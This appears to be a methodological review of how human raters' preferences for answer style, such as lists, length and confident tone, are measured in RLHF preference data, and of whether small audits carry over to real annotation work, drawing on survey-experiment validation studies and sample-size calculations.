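Two raters may choose different answers because they perceive the answers differently or because they want different things. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by asking seven people which of two answers was better overall and which had more of particular attributes. On 21 selected pairs of answers, any two raters agreed about the attributes 92.8 percent of the time but about the better answer only 57.6 percent of the time.

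The researchers had picked these pairs because language models disagreed about them, so the low overall agreement doesn't represent ordinary preference data. The high agreement on attributes is more informative, though the human study covered only 55 attribute comparisons. A much larger study with language models as judges showed the same pattern. In one example, 19 models split eight to eleven over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

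Auditors sometimes check an edit by asking raters whether the confident version sounds more confident. This evidence suggests that raters could agree completely on that and still disagree about which version is better. Agreement on attributes was also limited. When two language models chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64 percent of the time. Human raters may likewise agree more readily on an answer's style than on its accuracy, but a sample of seven people and 21 pairs is too small to tell.

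### Raters who contradict themselves

The same person may also choose differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, about what would happen if each had a usual favourite in every pair and picked it four times out of five. They repeated their choice 74 percent of the time where the first preference had been strong and 59 percent where it had been slight. General wishes seem to last longer. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92 percent of 530 returning participants agreed that what they had written about ideal AI behaviour some 22 months earlier still held, though they may have agreed partly because the words were their own.

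Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in existing data and found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in more than half of the 44 cases, the person probably had no real preference to report.

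Their other data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

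The 18.6 percent is not necessarily the share of labels that were wrong, because removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. The scale may also link consistency with severity, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore remove lenient ones, whose views may be genuine. The annotators were also rating harm rather than choosing between two answers.

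Raters with no view about the content could make a cue's measured effect smaller or larger. If they choose at random and make up a fifth of the pool, a cue that wins 60 percent of the other raters' choices will win 58 percent overall. But they may instead choose based on whatever is easiest to see, such as length or a neat list, which would make the effect of those cues larger. No published audit seems to have tested which happens.

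### Practice, fatigue and screening

Contractors who label thousands of pairs have had much more time than audit raters to get better at the task or bored with it. Practice might weaken a cue's effect if raters learn that long answers are often padded, or might just as easily strengthen it if they discover that judging by length lets them finish faster.

The limited evidence covers short sessions. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, raters worked faster as they went through 20 pairs, but their average scores did not drift. The researchers conclude that sessions of up to an hour are workable, and say that nobody had previously studied time on task for preference labelling. But a steady average doesn't show that raters kept using the same cues, because someone who starts by weighing accuracy and ends by weighing length could give the same average score throughout.

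Longer projects may be different. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in seven batches. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches where this happened. This looks like fatigue, but a study of three people labelling sentiment is weak evidence about preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for changes in a rater's state during the work, but treats such bias as an untested possibility.

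Fatigue would probably affect some cues more than others. A tired rater can still see at a glance that one answer has headings, but may not read closely enough to notice that "probably" has been changed to "certainly". Over a long shift, formatting might therefore influence ratings more and wording less. Volunteers may skim too. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot comparison site, warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully.

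Screening removes some careless raters. Broukhim and colleagues excluded people who preferred a nonsensical answer to a coherent one, about a tenth of those reading text. This kind of check catches people who aren't reading, but not careful readers who strongly prefer bullet points. Screening by background would not find raters who contradict themselves, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained little or none of the inconsistency. To find those raters, a developer would have to repeat some items and compare each rater's answers.

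Selecting raters for agreement with a company's own researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could have a larger effect on how raters respond to cues. If the researchers dislike padding, applicants who dislike it too will be more likely to pass the screening test, and the pool's taste for length will partly reflect the researchers' own. Nobody seems to have measured this, which would require giving the same edited pairs to applicants who passed and applicants who failed. No published audit appears to have compared newcomers with experienced contractors in this way either.

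## Does the way the task is set up change which cues count?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares the published accounts of how OpenAI's contractors and Anthropic's crowdworkers judged whether chatbot answers were helpful and harmless. OpenAI's researchers wanted raters to reproduce the researchers' own preferences, so they wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Raters who preferred confident answers could presumably act on that preference more freely at Anthropic.

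Task framing includes the instructions, the question, the answer options and the layout. An audit with different framing from the real data collection may find a different effect, even with the same people and responses.

### The question and its wording

Raters asked "Which answer is better?" must decide for themselves how much tone should count. Asking "Which answer is more accurate?" may not stop tone from influencing them, even though the question seems to exclude it, since the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed more factual errors in assertive answers.

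An auditor could measure how much the choice of question matters by asking raters two questions about each pair of answers. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) uses this design for a different purpose. Its 100 annotators judged 400 pairs, choosing which answer seemed more human and which they preferred, and the researchers counted how often the two majorities differed. An auditor could instead ask which answer is better and which is more accurate. The same count would then show how far those two questions are interchangeable, although a rater's first answer might influence the second.

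In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) ran the most direct experiment on instruction wording. They gave people and five language models the same two labelling tasks, rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in a text. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variants. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

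People's labels changed by a statistically significant amount in eight of the 18 comparisons with the basic instruction, when chance alone would produce about one such result. Changing a conjunction or putting the labels in capitals made no detectable difference. The largest shifts came from new answer options, such as a finer scale or synonyms for the emotions. These shifts were partly unavoidable, because people cannot pick a label that has been removed. Adding definitions or asking for a confidence score also shifted the offensiveness ratings. Asking people to be careful shifted the emotion labels but not the offensiveness ratings.

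The language models reacted strongly to some variants and hardly at all to others, while people's labels moved by similar amounts whichever variant they saw. Much of that movement was probably noise, since ten people per text is a small sample. Li and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to wording, but less so than models. Neither task involved preferences, so the study can't show how much a cue's effect would change. It suggests, though, that an auditor should put more effort into copying the real answer options and definitions than into matching every word.

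The purpose of a conversation may also affect what people value. PRISM's participants could talk about anything, about their values, or about a controversial topic. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, used a classifier to score how much reasoning and nuance each response contained. They then estimated how this score affected the response's chance of being its user's favourite. Going from the bottom to the top of the classifier's scale was worth about 0.8 logits in open conversations, 1.3 in conversations about values and 1.5 in controversial ones. (These figures are worked back from the paper's percentages, which overstate the effect of a small increase.)

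An audit that used only everyday questions might therefore underestimate how much raters care about reasoning when the topic is contentious. But participants chose the type of conversation themselves, and the topics and responses also differed, so the conversation's purpose may not have caused the difference.

### Guidelines that give a cue an official value

Some guidelines specify how much a cue should count. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, added direct comparisons to the separate scores in HelpSteer2. They told annotators to consider, in order, how well each response followed the prompt, its correctness, its formatting and its clarity. Better formatting counted in a response's favour, and unnecessary length counted against it. Annotators were supposed to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal responses and, if a question had no definite answer, to prefer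 the response that expressed uncertainty.

These rules cover structure, length and confidence, all of which researchers have audited. In an ordinary pair, formatting and length matter only after the annotator has considered the prompt and the facts. Two near-copies do equally well on both, so the annotator would choose between them using the rule about formatting or length. An audit under these guidelines would mostly measure whether annotators follow them.

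Examples can also work against the rules. To illustrate a slight preference, Wang and colleagues showed annotators two correct explanations of photosynthesis. The preferred one was much longer and had numbered steps, and the sample justification praised its formatting and additional facts. An annotator might remember that example better than the warning about unnecessary length.

Guidelines can affect ratings by directing raters' attention, even when they state no preference. In an appendix, Hosking and colleagues compare two groups of crowdworkers who scored the overall quality of the same responses. One group only gave scores, while the other first checked each response for a list of errors. For almost every type of error, overall scores correlated more strongly with the marked errors in the group that had checked for them. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that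 looking for particular errors made people give them more weight.

Priming may not be the whole explanation. In that group, the same people checked for errors and gave the scores, so anyone who misread a response could have marked a false error and lowered the score for the same reason. Average scores also differed very little between the groups, although one small change fits with priming. People who only gave scores rated the model Falcon 40B slightly above MPT 30B, at 3.79 against 3.76 out of 5. Those who had checked for errors rated it slightly below, at 3.66 against 3.77, and people had found more irrelevance and bad formatting in Falcon's responses.

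A recent competition produced a larger reversal. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two systems that search for documents and write reports from them. Assessors comparing whole reports preferred the first system on 13 of 17 topics. Its reports covered fewer of the required points but were shorter and easier to read. On another 25 topics, assessors listed the key facts from the documents before comparing the reports, and the second system did better. Listing facts may have made coverage matter more and readability less. However, the topics were different, the second system's lead was not statistically significant, and readability did not predict which topics the first system won.

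These results make the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues harder to interpret, because most of its raters were told to attend closely to content and formatting. Mentioning formatting may have suggested that it was a proper reason to choose a response, which would strengthen the preference for structure. Arena's voters follow no such guidelines, and their preference for formatting was weaker. The instruction to attend to content could also help explain why the audit's raters disliked jargon and leaned towards shorter answers. A hurried rater may take a long or technical answer as a sign of expertise, while a careful one notices that the extra words add little or that the terms are unexplained.

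The instruction might also have had the opposite effect for structure, if careful readers noticed that the list and the paragraph said the same thing. The audit had no group without the instruction, so its results cannot show what effect the instruction had.

### One response at a time or two together

In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. When each student saw only one dictionary, the average offer was higher for the intact one ($24) than for the torn one ($20). Students who saw both offered more for the torn one ($27) than for the intact one ($19).

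Hsee's explanation was that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing two dictionaries side by side makes the number of entries easier to judge, so people give it more weight. Hsee called judging one option alone separate evaluation, and judging options side by side joint evaluation.

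The word "probably" in the leaf answer is hard to judge on its own, like the number of entries in Hsee's dictionary example. A rater who sees only that answer has little reason to find the word too hesitant or suitably cautious, but it looks hesitant next to "certainly". An unbroken block of text is more like the dictionary's torn cover, since readers can dislike it without seeing a better-formatted version. Hsee's account therefore predicts that side-by-side comparison will increase the effect of confident wording more than the effect of structure.

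Audits and most real preference collection both use side-by-side comparison, but it makes different things easier to judge in each. If one ordinary answer dates an event to 1912 and the other to 1921, the rater knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the right date. Comparing ordinary answers also makes depth and relevance easier to judge. The near-copies used in audits contain the same facts and the same mistakes, so comparing them helps the rater judge only the edited cue. That cue may then get more weight than it would in an ordinary pair. Converting the result to logits would not correct for this, because the raters themselves value the cue differently.

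No published study seems to have tested this prediction on edited AI responses, but several have compared ratings with choices. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate individual answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open model, from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose the better of two answers or call them equal. When the researchers used the ratings to work out a winner for each pair, the result differed from the direct choice for 58 percent of 500 pairs.

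Two unrelated methods would have differed 67 percent of the time if the three outcomes were equally common. But much of the disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency between raters. When four people judged the same pairs side by side, the fourth agreed with the verdict of the other three only 62.7 percent of the time, even when a tie called by only one side counted as half an agreement. The 58 percent also includes pairs where one method produced a tie and the other a slight preference. In one of the paper's examples, people rated the more information-dense answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they compared the two. Hsee's account would predict this if errors are easier to see in comparison, but it is only one example.

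The method also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues built two systems, one using a reward model trained on choices and the other using one trained on ratings. GPT-3.5 supplied both kinds of label. When people judged by choosing, the choice-based system led the base model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-based system led it by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the leads were 4 and 5 points.

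Newer data show much closer agreement between ratings and choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the strength of annotators' preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. High agreement is unsurprising because the same annotators gave the preferences and the scores, one straight after the other, and the researchers averaged the most similar answers. Still, in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators consistently preferred one response. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) likewise treats ratings as a poor way to separate items of similar quality. Near-copies are usually close in quality, so an audit that collects ratings may miss an effect that choices would reveal.

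Turning scores into winners can even reverse an effect. In the PRISM analysis, more toxic (rude or disrespectful) responses got lower scores on average but were more likely to be the user's favourite. Responses that asked follow-up questions showed the same reversal. This can happen when responses with a feature win often but narrowly, and lose badly when they lose. Suppose a blunt answer beats its rival by 5 points in 60 percent of conversations and loses by 40 points in the rest. It wins most of the time but scores 13 points lower on average. A reward model would learn to reward bluntness if trained only on winners and to penalise it if trained on scores. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that training on pairwise preferences may lose this kind of detail.

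### Whether raters can call a tie

Bharadwaj and colleagues let raters call a tie in their audit. Wang and colleagues did not, because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences rather than avoid choosing. Their annotators could reject both responses only if both had serious faults. Some still wrote in their justifications that the responses were equally good.

This choice can greatly change a cue's apparent effect. Suppose 48 percent of raters prefer a structured answer, 12 percent prefer a plain one, and 40 percent see no difference.

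| Rule for raters who see no difference | Share of choices for the structured answer | Apparent effect in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tie, which the analysis leaves out | 80% | 1.39 |
| Guess | 68% | 0.75 |
| Choose the shorter answer, here the plain one | 48% | −0.08 |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. The last row follows the tie-breaking rule in HelpSteer2-Preference, which would hide a clear preference for structure among people who have one. No preference study seems to have randomly assigned raters to conditions with and without a tie option, so we don't know whether undecided raters guess or rely on an easy cue such as length.

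Whether undecided pairs are kept after labelling also matters. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22 percent of pairs in which annotators' preferences averaged about zero. Many pairs of near-copies would probably fall into that group, so an audit of them would have little bearing on the labels used to train the reward model.

### What raters write about their choices

Having to explain a choice might change it, because some qualities are easier to put into words than others. In a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students who had to analyse their reasons for liking posters chose different posters from students who did not, and were less satisfied with their choices weeks later. A rater who must write a justification might similarly give more weight to a numbered list, which is easy to mention, than to a pleasant rhythm.

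The Bamberg study found no significant change in emotion labels when people had to justify them, though the survey then took about 16 minutes instead of seven or eight. But naming an emotion is a different task from choosing between answers, and the study did not test justifications on the offensiveness task.

Researchers also use justifications as evidence of what influenced raters. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference wrote about 100 words to justify each choice, and a language model classified roughly 6,600 of these justifications by what they discussed. Only 5.9 percent mentioned what the paper calls stylistic factors. Wang and colleagues suggest that their guidance to focus on substance had worked, but their definition of style covers only ten kinds of tone. The table shows how some other features were classified.

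| Feature discussed | Share of justifications | Counted as stylistic |
|---|---|---|
| How informative the response was | 63.7% | No |
| How well written it was | 38.0% | No |
| Length or brevity | 23.6% | No |
| Structure | 13.5% | No |
| How engaging it was | 2.7% | Yes |
| Authoritative or assertive tone | 0.3% | Yes |

Annotators discussed length and structure, two of the main cues in audits, fairly often. The shares depend on the counting method. A keyword search found correctness in 12.9 percent of justifications, while the language model found it in 61.4 percent.

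Even the 0.3 percent for assertive tone does not show that tone had little effect. If a confident tone makes an answer seem more accurate, as Hosking and colleagues' results suggest, the annotator will sincerely write that it was more accurate. The guidelines also made correctness a better reason than tone, so an annotator who noticed the tone might not have mentioned it. People can also give reasons for choices they never made, as they did when Wu secretly swapped their preferred answers. Without a group that received different guidelines, nobody can tell whether the guidance reduced the influence of style or only how many people wrote about it.

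Records of what raters read offer a partial check. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people on Prolific each judged ten pairs of responses, with all the text blurred until they moved the mouse over it. They skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly near the end. In 54 percent of trials they went back to something they had already read, most often the response they later chose.

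Such records can cast doubt on a stated reason, for instance when a rater calls one answer more accurate after reading only the first half of the other. They are otherwise harder to interpret, because raters may skip the end of a response they have already rejected, or read words that don't influence their choice. Blurring could also weaken cues that people normally take in at a glance, such as headings. These annotators had to choose their reasons from helpfulness, accuracy, concision, harmlessness and "other", so they could not name tone or formatting.

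Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they read carefully either. Annotators who agreed had uncovered 58 percent of the words, and those who disagreed had uncovered 57 percent. Two people who skim the same pair of responses may agree because both noticed the same list.

### Time and pay

Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers 60 pence for each pair of responses they checked for errors. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the prompt, which might be a whole news article, check both responses for several kinds of error, and look up any doubtful facts. The short time could be one reason they missed most of the factual errors. People who only gave quality scores earned 30 pence a pair, which implies they spent less than a minute and a half on each.

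Paying annotators per pair rewards speed, and speed, like fatigue, may make them rely more on easily seen cues. No published preference study seems to have tested this by randomly varying pay or time limits, and records of how long raters took are a poor substitute. In the mouse-tracking study, annotators who disagreed with each other had read more slowly than those who agreed, probably because difficult pairs take longer and also divide opinion. Comparing fast and slow labels would therefore mix the effect of haste with the effect of difficulty.

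## How can an audit support claims about real preference collection?

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, and accepted or rejected the applicant by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tested whether these attributes had the same influence in survey experiments with invented applicants as in the real votes.

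### The Swiss test

The researchers recruited 1,979 citizens from the municipalities that had held such votes. Each person completed ten tasks in one of five designs. The vignette designs described applicants in a short paragraph, much as the leaflets had, while the conjoint designs listed their attributes in a table. In four designs, people saw either one applicant at a time or two together, and accepted or rejected each. In the fifth, they had to choose between two applicants. Students and staff at a university in Zurich also completed this forced-choice version.

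The table compares the effects of 21 attribute values in each survey with their effects in the real votes. The last column gives the correlation between two sets of predicted rejection rates for the real applicants, one based on the survey and the other on the votes.

| Design | Average error | Largest error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 points | 9 points | 0.75 |
| Two applicants, paragraph | 3 points | 15 points | 0.49 |
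| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | 0.58 |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 0.44 |
| One applicant, table | 5 points | 19 points | 0.49 |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | 0.23 |

An average error of 2 points is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the real effects were close to zero and therefore easy to match. The one large effect is a better test. Real voters had rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands, and the best design, the paired table, showed almost the same gap. The single paragraph looked most like the leaflets but showed no clear effect of origin.

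Hainmueller and colleagues think attention explains this. With single paragraphs, 72 percent of people accepted every applicant, compared with 56 percent for the paired table. Anyone who accepts everybody shows no preference for any attribute, which pulls all the estimated effects towards zero. An audit that looks like real labelling but bores its raters could likewise underestimate its cues' effects.

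Several conditions helped the survey results match the real votes. The respondents came from the same municipalities as the voters, and the main analysis used only people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. The university sample, which did not resemble the voters in this way, showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants and a 10-point penalty for Germans. More importantly, voters and respondents saw the same short list of attributes, so the researchers could estimate each attribute's effect in the real votes with little risk that an unmeasured factor was responsible.

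Nobody can write such a list for two chatbot answers, so ordinary preference labels are a much poorer benchmark than the Swiss votes. Even with these advantages, the surveys estimated effects more accurately than overall rates. The paired table predicted a rejection rate of 21 percent for the real applicants, but voters had rejected 37 percent.

### Where survey choices and real behaviour differed

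Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found a much weaker match between survey answers and real behavior in Germany. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers offering apprenticeships, and eight weeks later asked the same employers to judge similar applicants in a survey. In the field, a Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points. Among the 480 employers who completed the survey, it made no difference. Having dropped out of university gave applicants a small, statistically insignificant advantage in the field but a 5-point disadvantage in the survey.

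The researchers concluded that such surveys are unsuitable for studying hiring. Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, objects that the two experiments differed in too many ways. All the applicants in the field experiment had satisfactory grades, a middling social background and at least an upper-secondary education, whereas the survey varied all three. Only 310 of the survey's 3,840 profiles matched the field experiment on these traits. The experiments also differed in names, photographs and the amount of detail.

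Forster and Neugebauer checked that their result held for survey profiles with the same grades and social background. But employers judged most of those profiles after seeing stronger and weaker ones, which could have changed how much a name mattered. The study is good evidence that a careful survey can miss a real effect, but it can't show why.

Petzold and Wolbring, in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, made the survey and the real situation more alike. They randomly split 280 students into two groups. One group received a seemingly misdirected email telling someone else about a scholarship. The other group saw a picture of the email and said what they would do. Two thirds of the survey group said they would definitely alert the sender, but only 38 percent of those who got the email did so. A larger scholarship made people more helpful in both groups, and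 an Arabic name had no clear effect in either. But with 140 people per group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the effects differed in size.

The gap between hypothetical and real behaviour can affect estimated causes as well as rates. Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 rural residents in China about land disputes. Imaginary disputes led people to overstate how readily they would take legal action, and gave significantly different results from real ones for the influence of political connections and legal knowledge. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reviewed 16 validation studies and found that surveys often identified the right influences when acting demanded little or social norms were weak, but did badly when norms were strong and acting demanded a lot, as in hiring.

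Preference labelling should be one of the easier cases because there is little room for a gap between intention and action. An employer who ticks a box in a survey doesn't have to interview anyone, but a rater who clicks on the better answer in an audit does exactly what a rater does in real collection. But Pickett's objection still applies in full, because audits and real collections differ in their answer pairs, raters and instructions.

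### Using the live queue

The most direct way for an audit to match the raters and instructions of real preference collection is to place edited responses in the queue that a company's raters are already working through. This also matches the pay, the interface and the boredom of the work.

Placing test pairs in a live annotation queue does not make the pairs themselves realistic. Two near-copies would stand out at least as much there as on Prolific, since the rater may have just judged fifty ordinary pairs. It is better to take an ordinary pair and edit only one response, showing some raters the version with the cue and others the version without it. Both groups compare it with the same unedited alternative. The difference in how often the edited response wins is then the cue's effect in pairs like those the company collects.

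This result still comes from one queue at one time, and the effect may change if the company changes its guidelines or its next model writes differently. Outside researchers usually have no access to such a queue, so they need other ways to approximate the target distribution.

### Giving the other features realistic frequencies

One alternative is to vary several cues at once. Two versions each of length, tone and list formatting make eight kinds of response, and comparing them can show whether tone matters more in long answers. The average effect of tone will depend on how often each kind appears. De la Cuesta and colleagues developed three ways of setting these frequencies for experiments on political candidates.

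In joint randomisation, each combination of the listed features appears as often as it does in the target distribution. This requires no assumption about how the features interact, but the researcher must know how common every combination is.

Marginal randomisation requires only the overall frequency of each feature. Suppose half of all answers are long, and 70 percent of long answers and 10 percent of short ones contain lists. Lists then appear in 40 percent of answers. If the researcher assigns length and lists independently at their overall rates, 20 percent of the experimental answers will be short with a list, compared with 5 percent of real answers. The estimated average effect of a confident tone will still be right if that effect depends on length and on lists separately, but wrong if there is a three-way interaction, for instance if confidence annoys raters only in short answers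 with lists.

De la Cuesta and colleagues expect such interactions to matter less than two-way ones in most applications, and describe a statistical test to detect them. But when effects are measured in percentage points, the Bradley-Terry curve produces some of these interactions by itself, so marginal randomisation is riskier when the other features have large effects.

The third method, mixed randomisation, suits an audit of one cue best. The researcher gives the cue to a random half of the responses and lets all other features follow their joint distribution. For candidates, this means collecting data on real politicians. For chatbot answers, a random sample of real pairs already has the right joint distribution, including features nobody has thought to list, and editing one response in each pair preserves nearly all of it. However, some edits make no sense, such as adding a list to a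 one-sentence answer, so the result can cover only responses that could plausibly have been written with or without the cue.

### Reweighting an experiment that already exists

A researcher who has already run an experiment on the wrong mix of texts may be able to adjust the results. Text-Transport, the method that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each text a weight:

weight of text x = probability of x in the target collection / probability of x in the experiment

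One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to predict which collection a text comes from. If the two collections are equally large and the classifier gives a text an 80 percent chance of coming from the target, readers' reactions to that text get a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The other way is to prompt a language model to write in the style of each collection and compare the probabilities it assigns to the text under the two prompts.

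Lin and colleagues tested the method by splitting data sets in two and using one part to predict readers' average reaction to the other. It worked well on Amazon reviews, where the researchers had generated the reactions themselves and knew the correct weights. On sentences rated for how positive they sounded, the classifier's estimate moved in the right direction but was still significantly off, while the language model's estimate matched the target. On hate speech, the language model's estimate was close, but its margin of error was wide enough to include the averages for both parts. These results are promising, but preference data would probably be harder, since the weights would have to describe pairs of responses.

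Text-Transport also requires overlap, meaning that any text that could occur in the target collection must be possible in the experiment. Reactions to technical manuals, for example, could not be reweighted to estimate reactions to Shakespeare's poetry. Most single-factor audits don't meet this requirement. An audit of near-copies has no pairs that set a long, correct answer against a short, wrong one, so it has no such pairs to weight more heavily. Text-Transport also estimates natural effects rather than isolated ones.

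Even where the collections overlap, reweighting costs precision. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure the loss with a standard formula:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose half of an experiment's 1,000 pairs have a correct answer and half have a wrong one, while 90 percent of the target's answers are correct. The correct ones get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and the wrong ones 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 1,640, so the experiment is about as informative as one with 610 equally weighted pairs. If only 10 percent of the experiment's answers had been correct, that number would fall to 123. Matching the target's mix before collecting the choices is much more efficient.

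### Matching pairs that already exist

Researchers can also search existing preference data for pairs of responses that are similar in length, accuracy and tone, but where only one has a list. Both the responses and the labels then come from real preference collection. Pairs in which the same model answered the same prompt twice are especially useful, because the response with the list can't have come from a better model.

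Matching holds constant only the features the researcher has measured, so it has the same weakness as a regression on ordinary data. Close matching also discards most of the data, and the pairs that remain may be unusual. With a large log, researchers can use matching to check quickly whether an audit's result is plausible, but it can't replace random assignment.

### How many pairs an interaction needs

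These designs are all meant to measure how a cue's effect varies, which takes far more data than showing that the cue has an effect. With 100 independent pairs and a win rate near 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, and the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 points either way. If the pairs are split evenly by a second cue, such as length, each half has 50 pairs and a standard error of 7.1 points. The difference between the halves then has a standard error of √(7.1² + 7.1²), or 10 points, and a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

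The table shows how many pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Effect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| The cue wins 60% of choices instead of 50% | 196 |
| It wins 65% in long answers and 55% in short ones | 784 |
| It wins 62.5% in long answers and 57.5% in short ones | 3,136 |

The interaction in the second row is as large as the main effect, at 10 points, and requires four times the sample. The interaction in the last row is half as large and requires 16 times the sample. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, derives the same figure from the doubled standard error and the assumption that interactions are usually smaller than main effects. By this standard, an audit with 100 pairs per cue provides almost no information about interactions.

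Adding raters to each pair helps less than adding pairs. If three people judge each of 100 pairs and their choices on the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, their 300 votes provide about as much information as 188 independent votes.

Whether an effect transfers is also a question about an interaction, this time between the cue and the setting. Testing it requires estimating the difference between the effect in the audit and the effect in real data, with a margin of error. Petzold and Wolbring had too few participants for such a test. An effect that is significant in the audit but not in real data may still have transferred, because the real dataset may have been too small to detect it. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists treating that pattern as evidence of a difference among the reasons why so many studies seem to find interactions.

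### A complete study of list formatting

To find out whether its own paid raters share the preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, a company could run three experiments that use the same edits.

| Experiment | Raters | What each rater compares | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Prolific workers | The list and prose versions of one response | 1,600 |
| In-house audit | The company's raters | The list and prose versions of one response | 1,600 |
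| Live experiment | The company's raters | The list or the prose version with an ordinary rival | 3,200 |

The researchers sample pairs at random from those waiting for labels and randomly pick one response from each. They keep a pair if the chosen response makes at least three parallel points, so that either format would be natural. They report how many pairs they keep, because the result applies only to those pairs.

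A language model rewrites the chosen response as a list, then turns the list back into prose, keeping the wording. Raters see these two rewrites. In the live experiment, a coin toss decides which one appears, and the other response in the pair is unchanged. Another 800 pairs keep the original response, to show whether rewriting alone affects how often the response wins.

Before anyone votes, readers who don't know the study's purpose check the edits by listing the factual claims in both versions of 200 responses. Other readers rate single versions for confidence and completeness. The researchers decide in advance what they will accept, such as identical claims in 95 percent of cases and average lengths within 5 percent. If the edits fail, they revise the instructions and start again.

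The company randomly assigns each rater to either the in-house audit or the live experiment, not both, because anyone who had seen hundreds of near-copies would know what the study was about. Both groups work under the usual guidelines, pay and rules about ties. Each rater judges many pairs so that the analysis can distinguish whether raters are indifferent to lists or disagree about them. Raters answer the detection questions after their last choice. If raters in the live experiment can easily pick out the edited responses, the pairs were less ordinary than intended.

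Suppose the list version wins 80 percent of choices in the outside audit, an effect of 1.4 logits. The predicted effect in the live experiment depends on how strongly raters favor one response over the other in ordinary pairs. The researchers can estimate this by having a second rater judge 1,000 of the live pairs that show the prose version. If every pair had a gap of two logits, in either direction, two raters would agree 79 percent of the time. Adding 1.4 logits to the response selected for the list version would then raise its win rate from 50 to 66 percent, a predicted effect of 16 points. If the raters agreed only 65 percent of the time, the pairs would be closer and the predicted effect would be 24 points. This calculation treats all disagreement as randomness in close choices, and lasting differences in taste would complicate it.

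*Analysis.* The main result is the chosen response's win rate with a list minus its win rate without one. With 3,200 pairs, its margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. Error in the outside audit makes the prediction uncertain by about 1.6 points, so the difference between prediction and result has a margin of roughly 4 points, plus any error from the agreement rate. The standard errors must also account for each rater judging many pairs. The researchers specify one interaction in advance, between lists and length. Its margin of error would be about 7 points, so the study could detect only a large interaction.

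The researchers also decide beforehand how large a prediction error they would tolerate, for example 8 points, or half the predicted effect. If the live effect is between 12 and 20 points, its whole margin of error lies within that tolerance, and the audit's result has transferred. If the effect is below 4 points or above 28, the whole margin lies outside the tolerance, and the prediction has failed. Results between these ranges may still confirm the effect's direction, but they don't settle its size.

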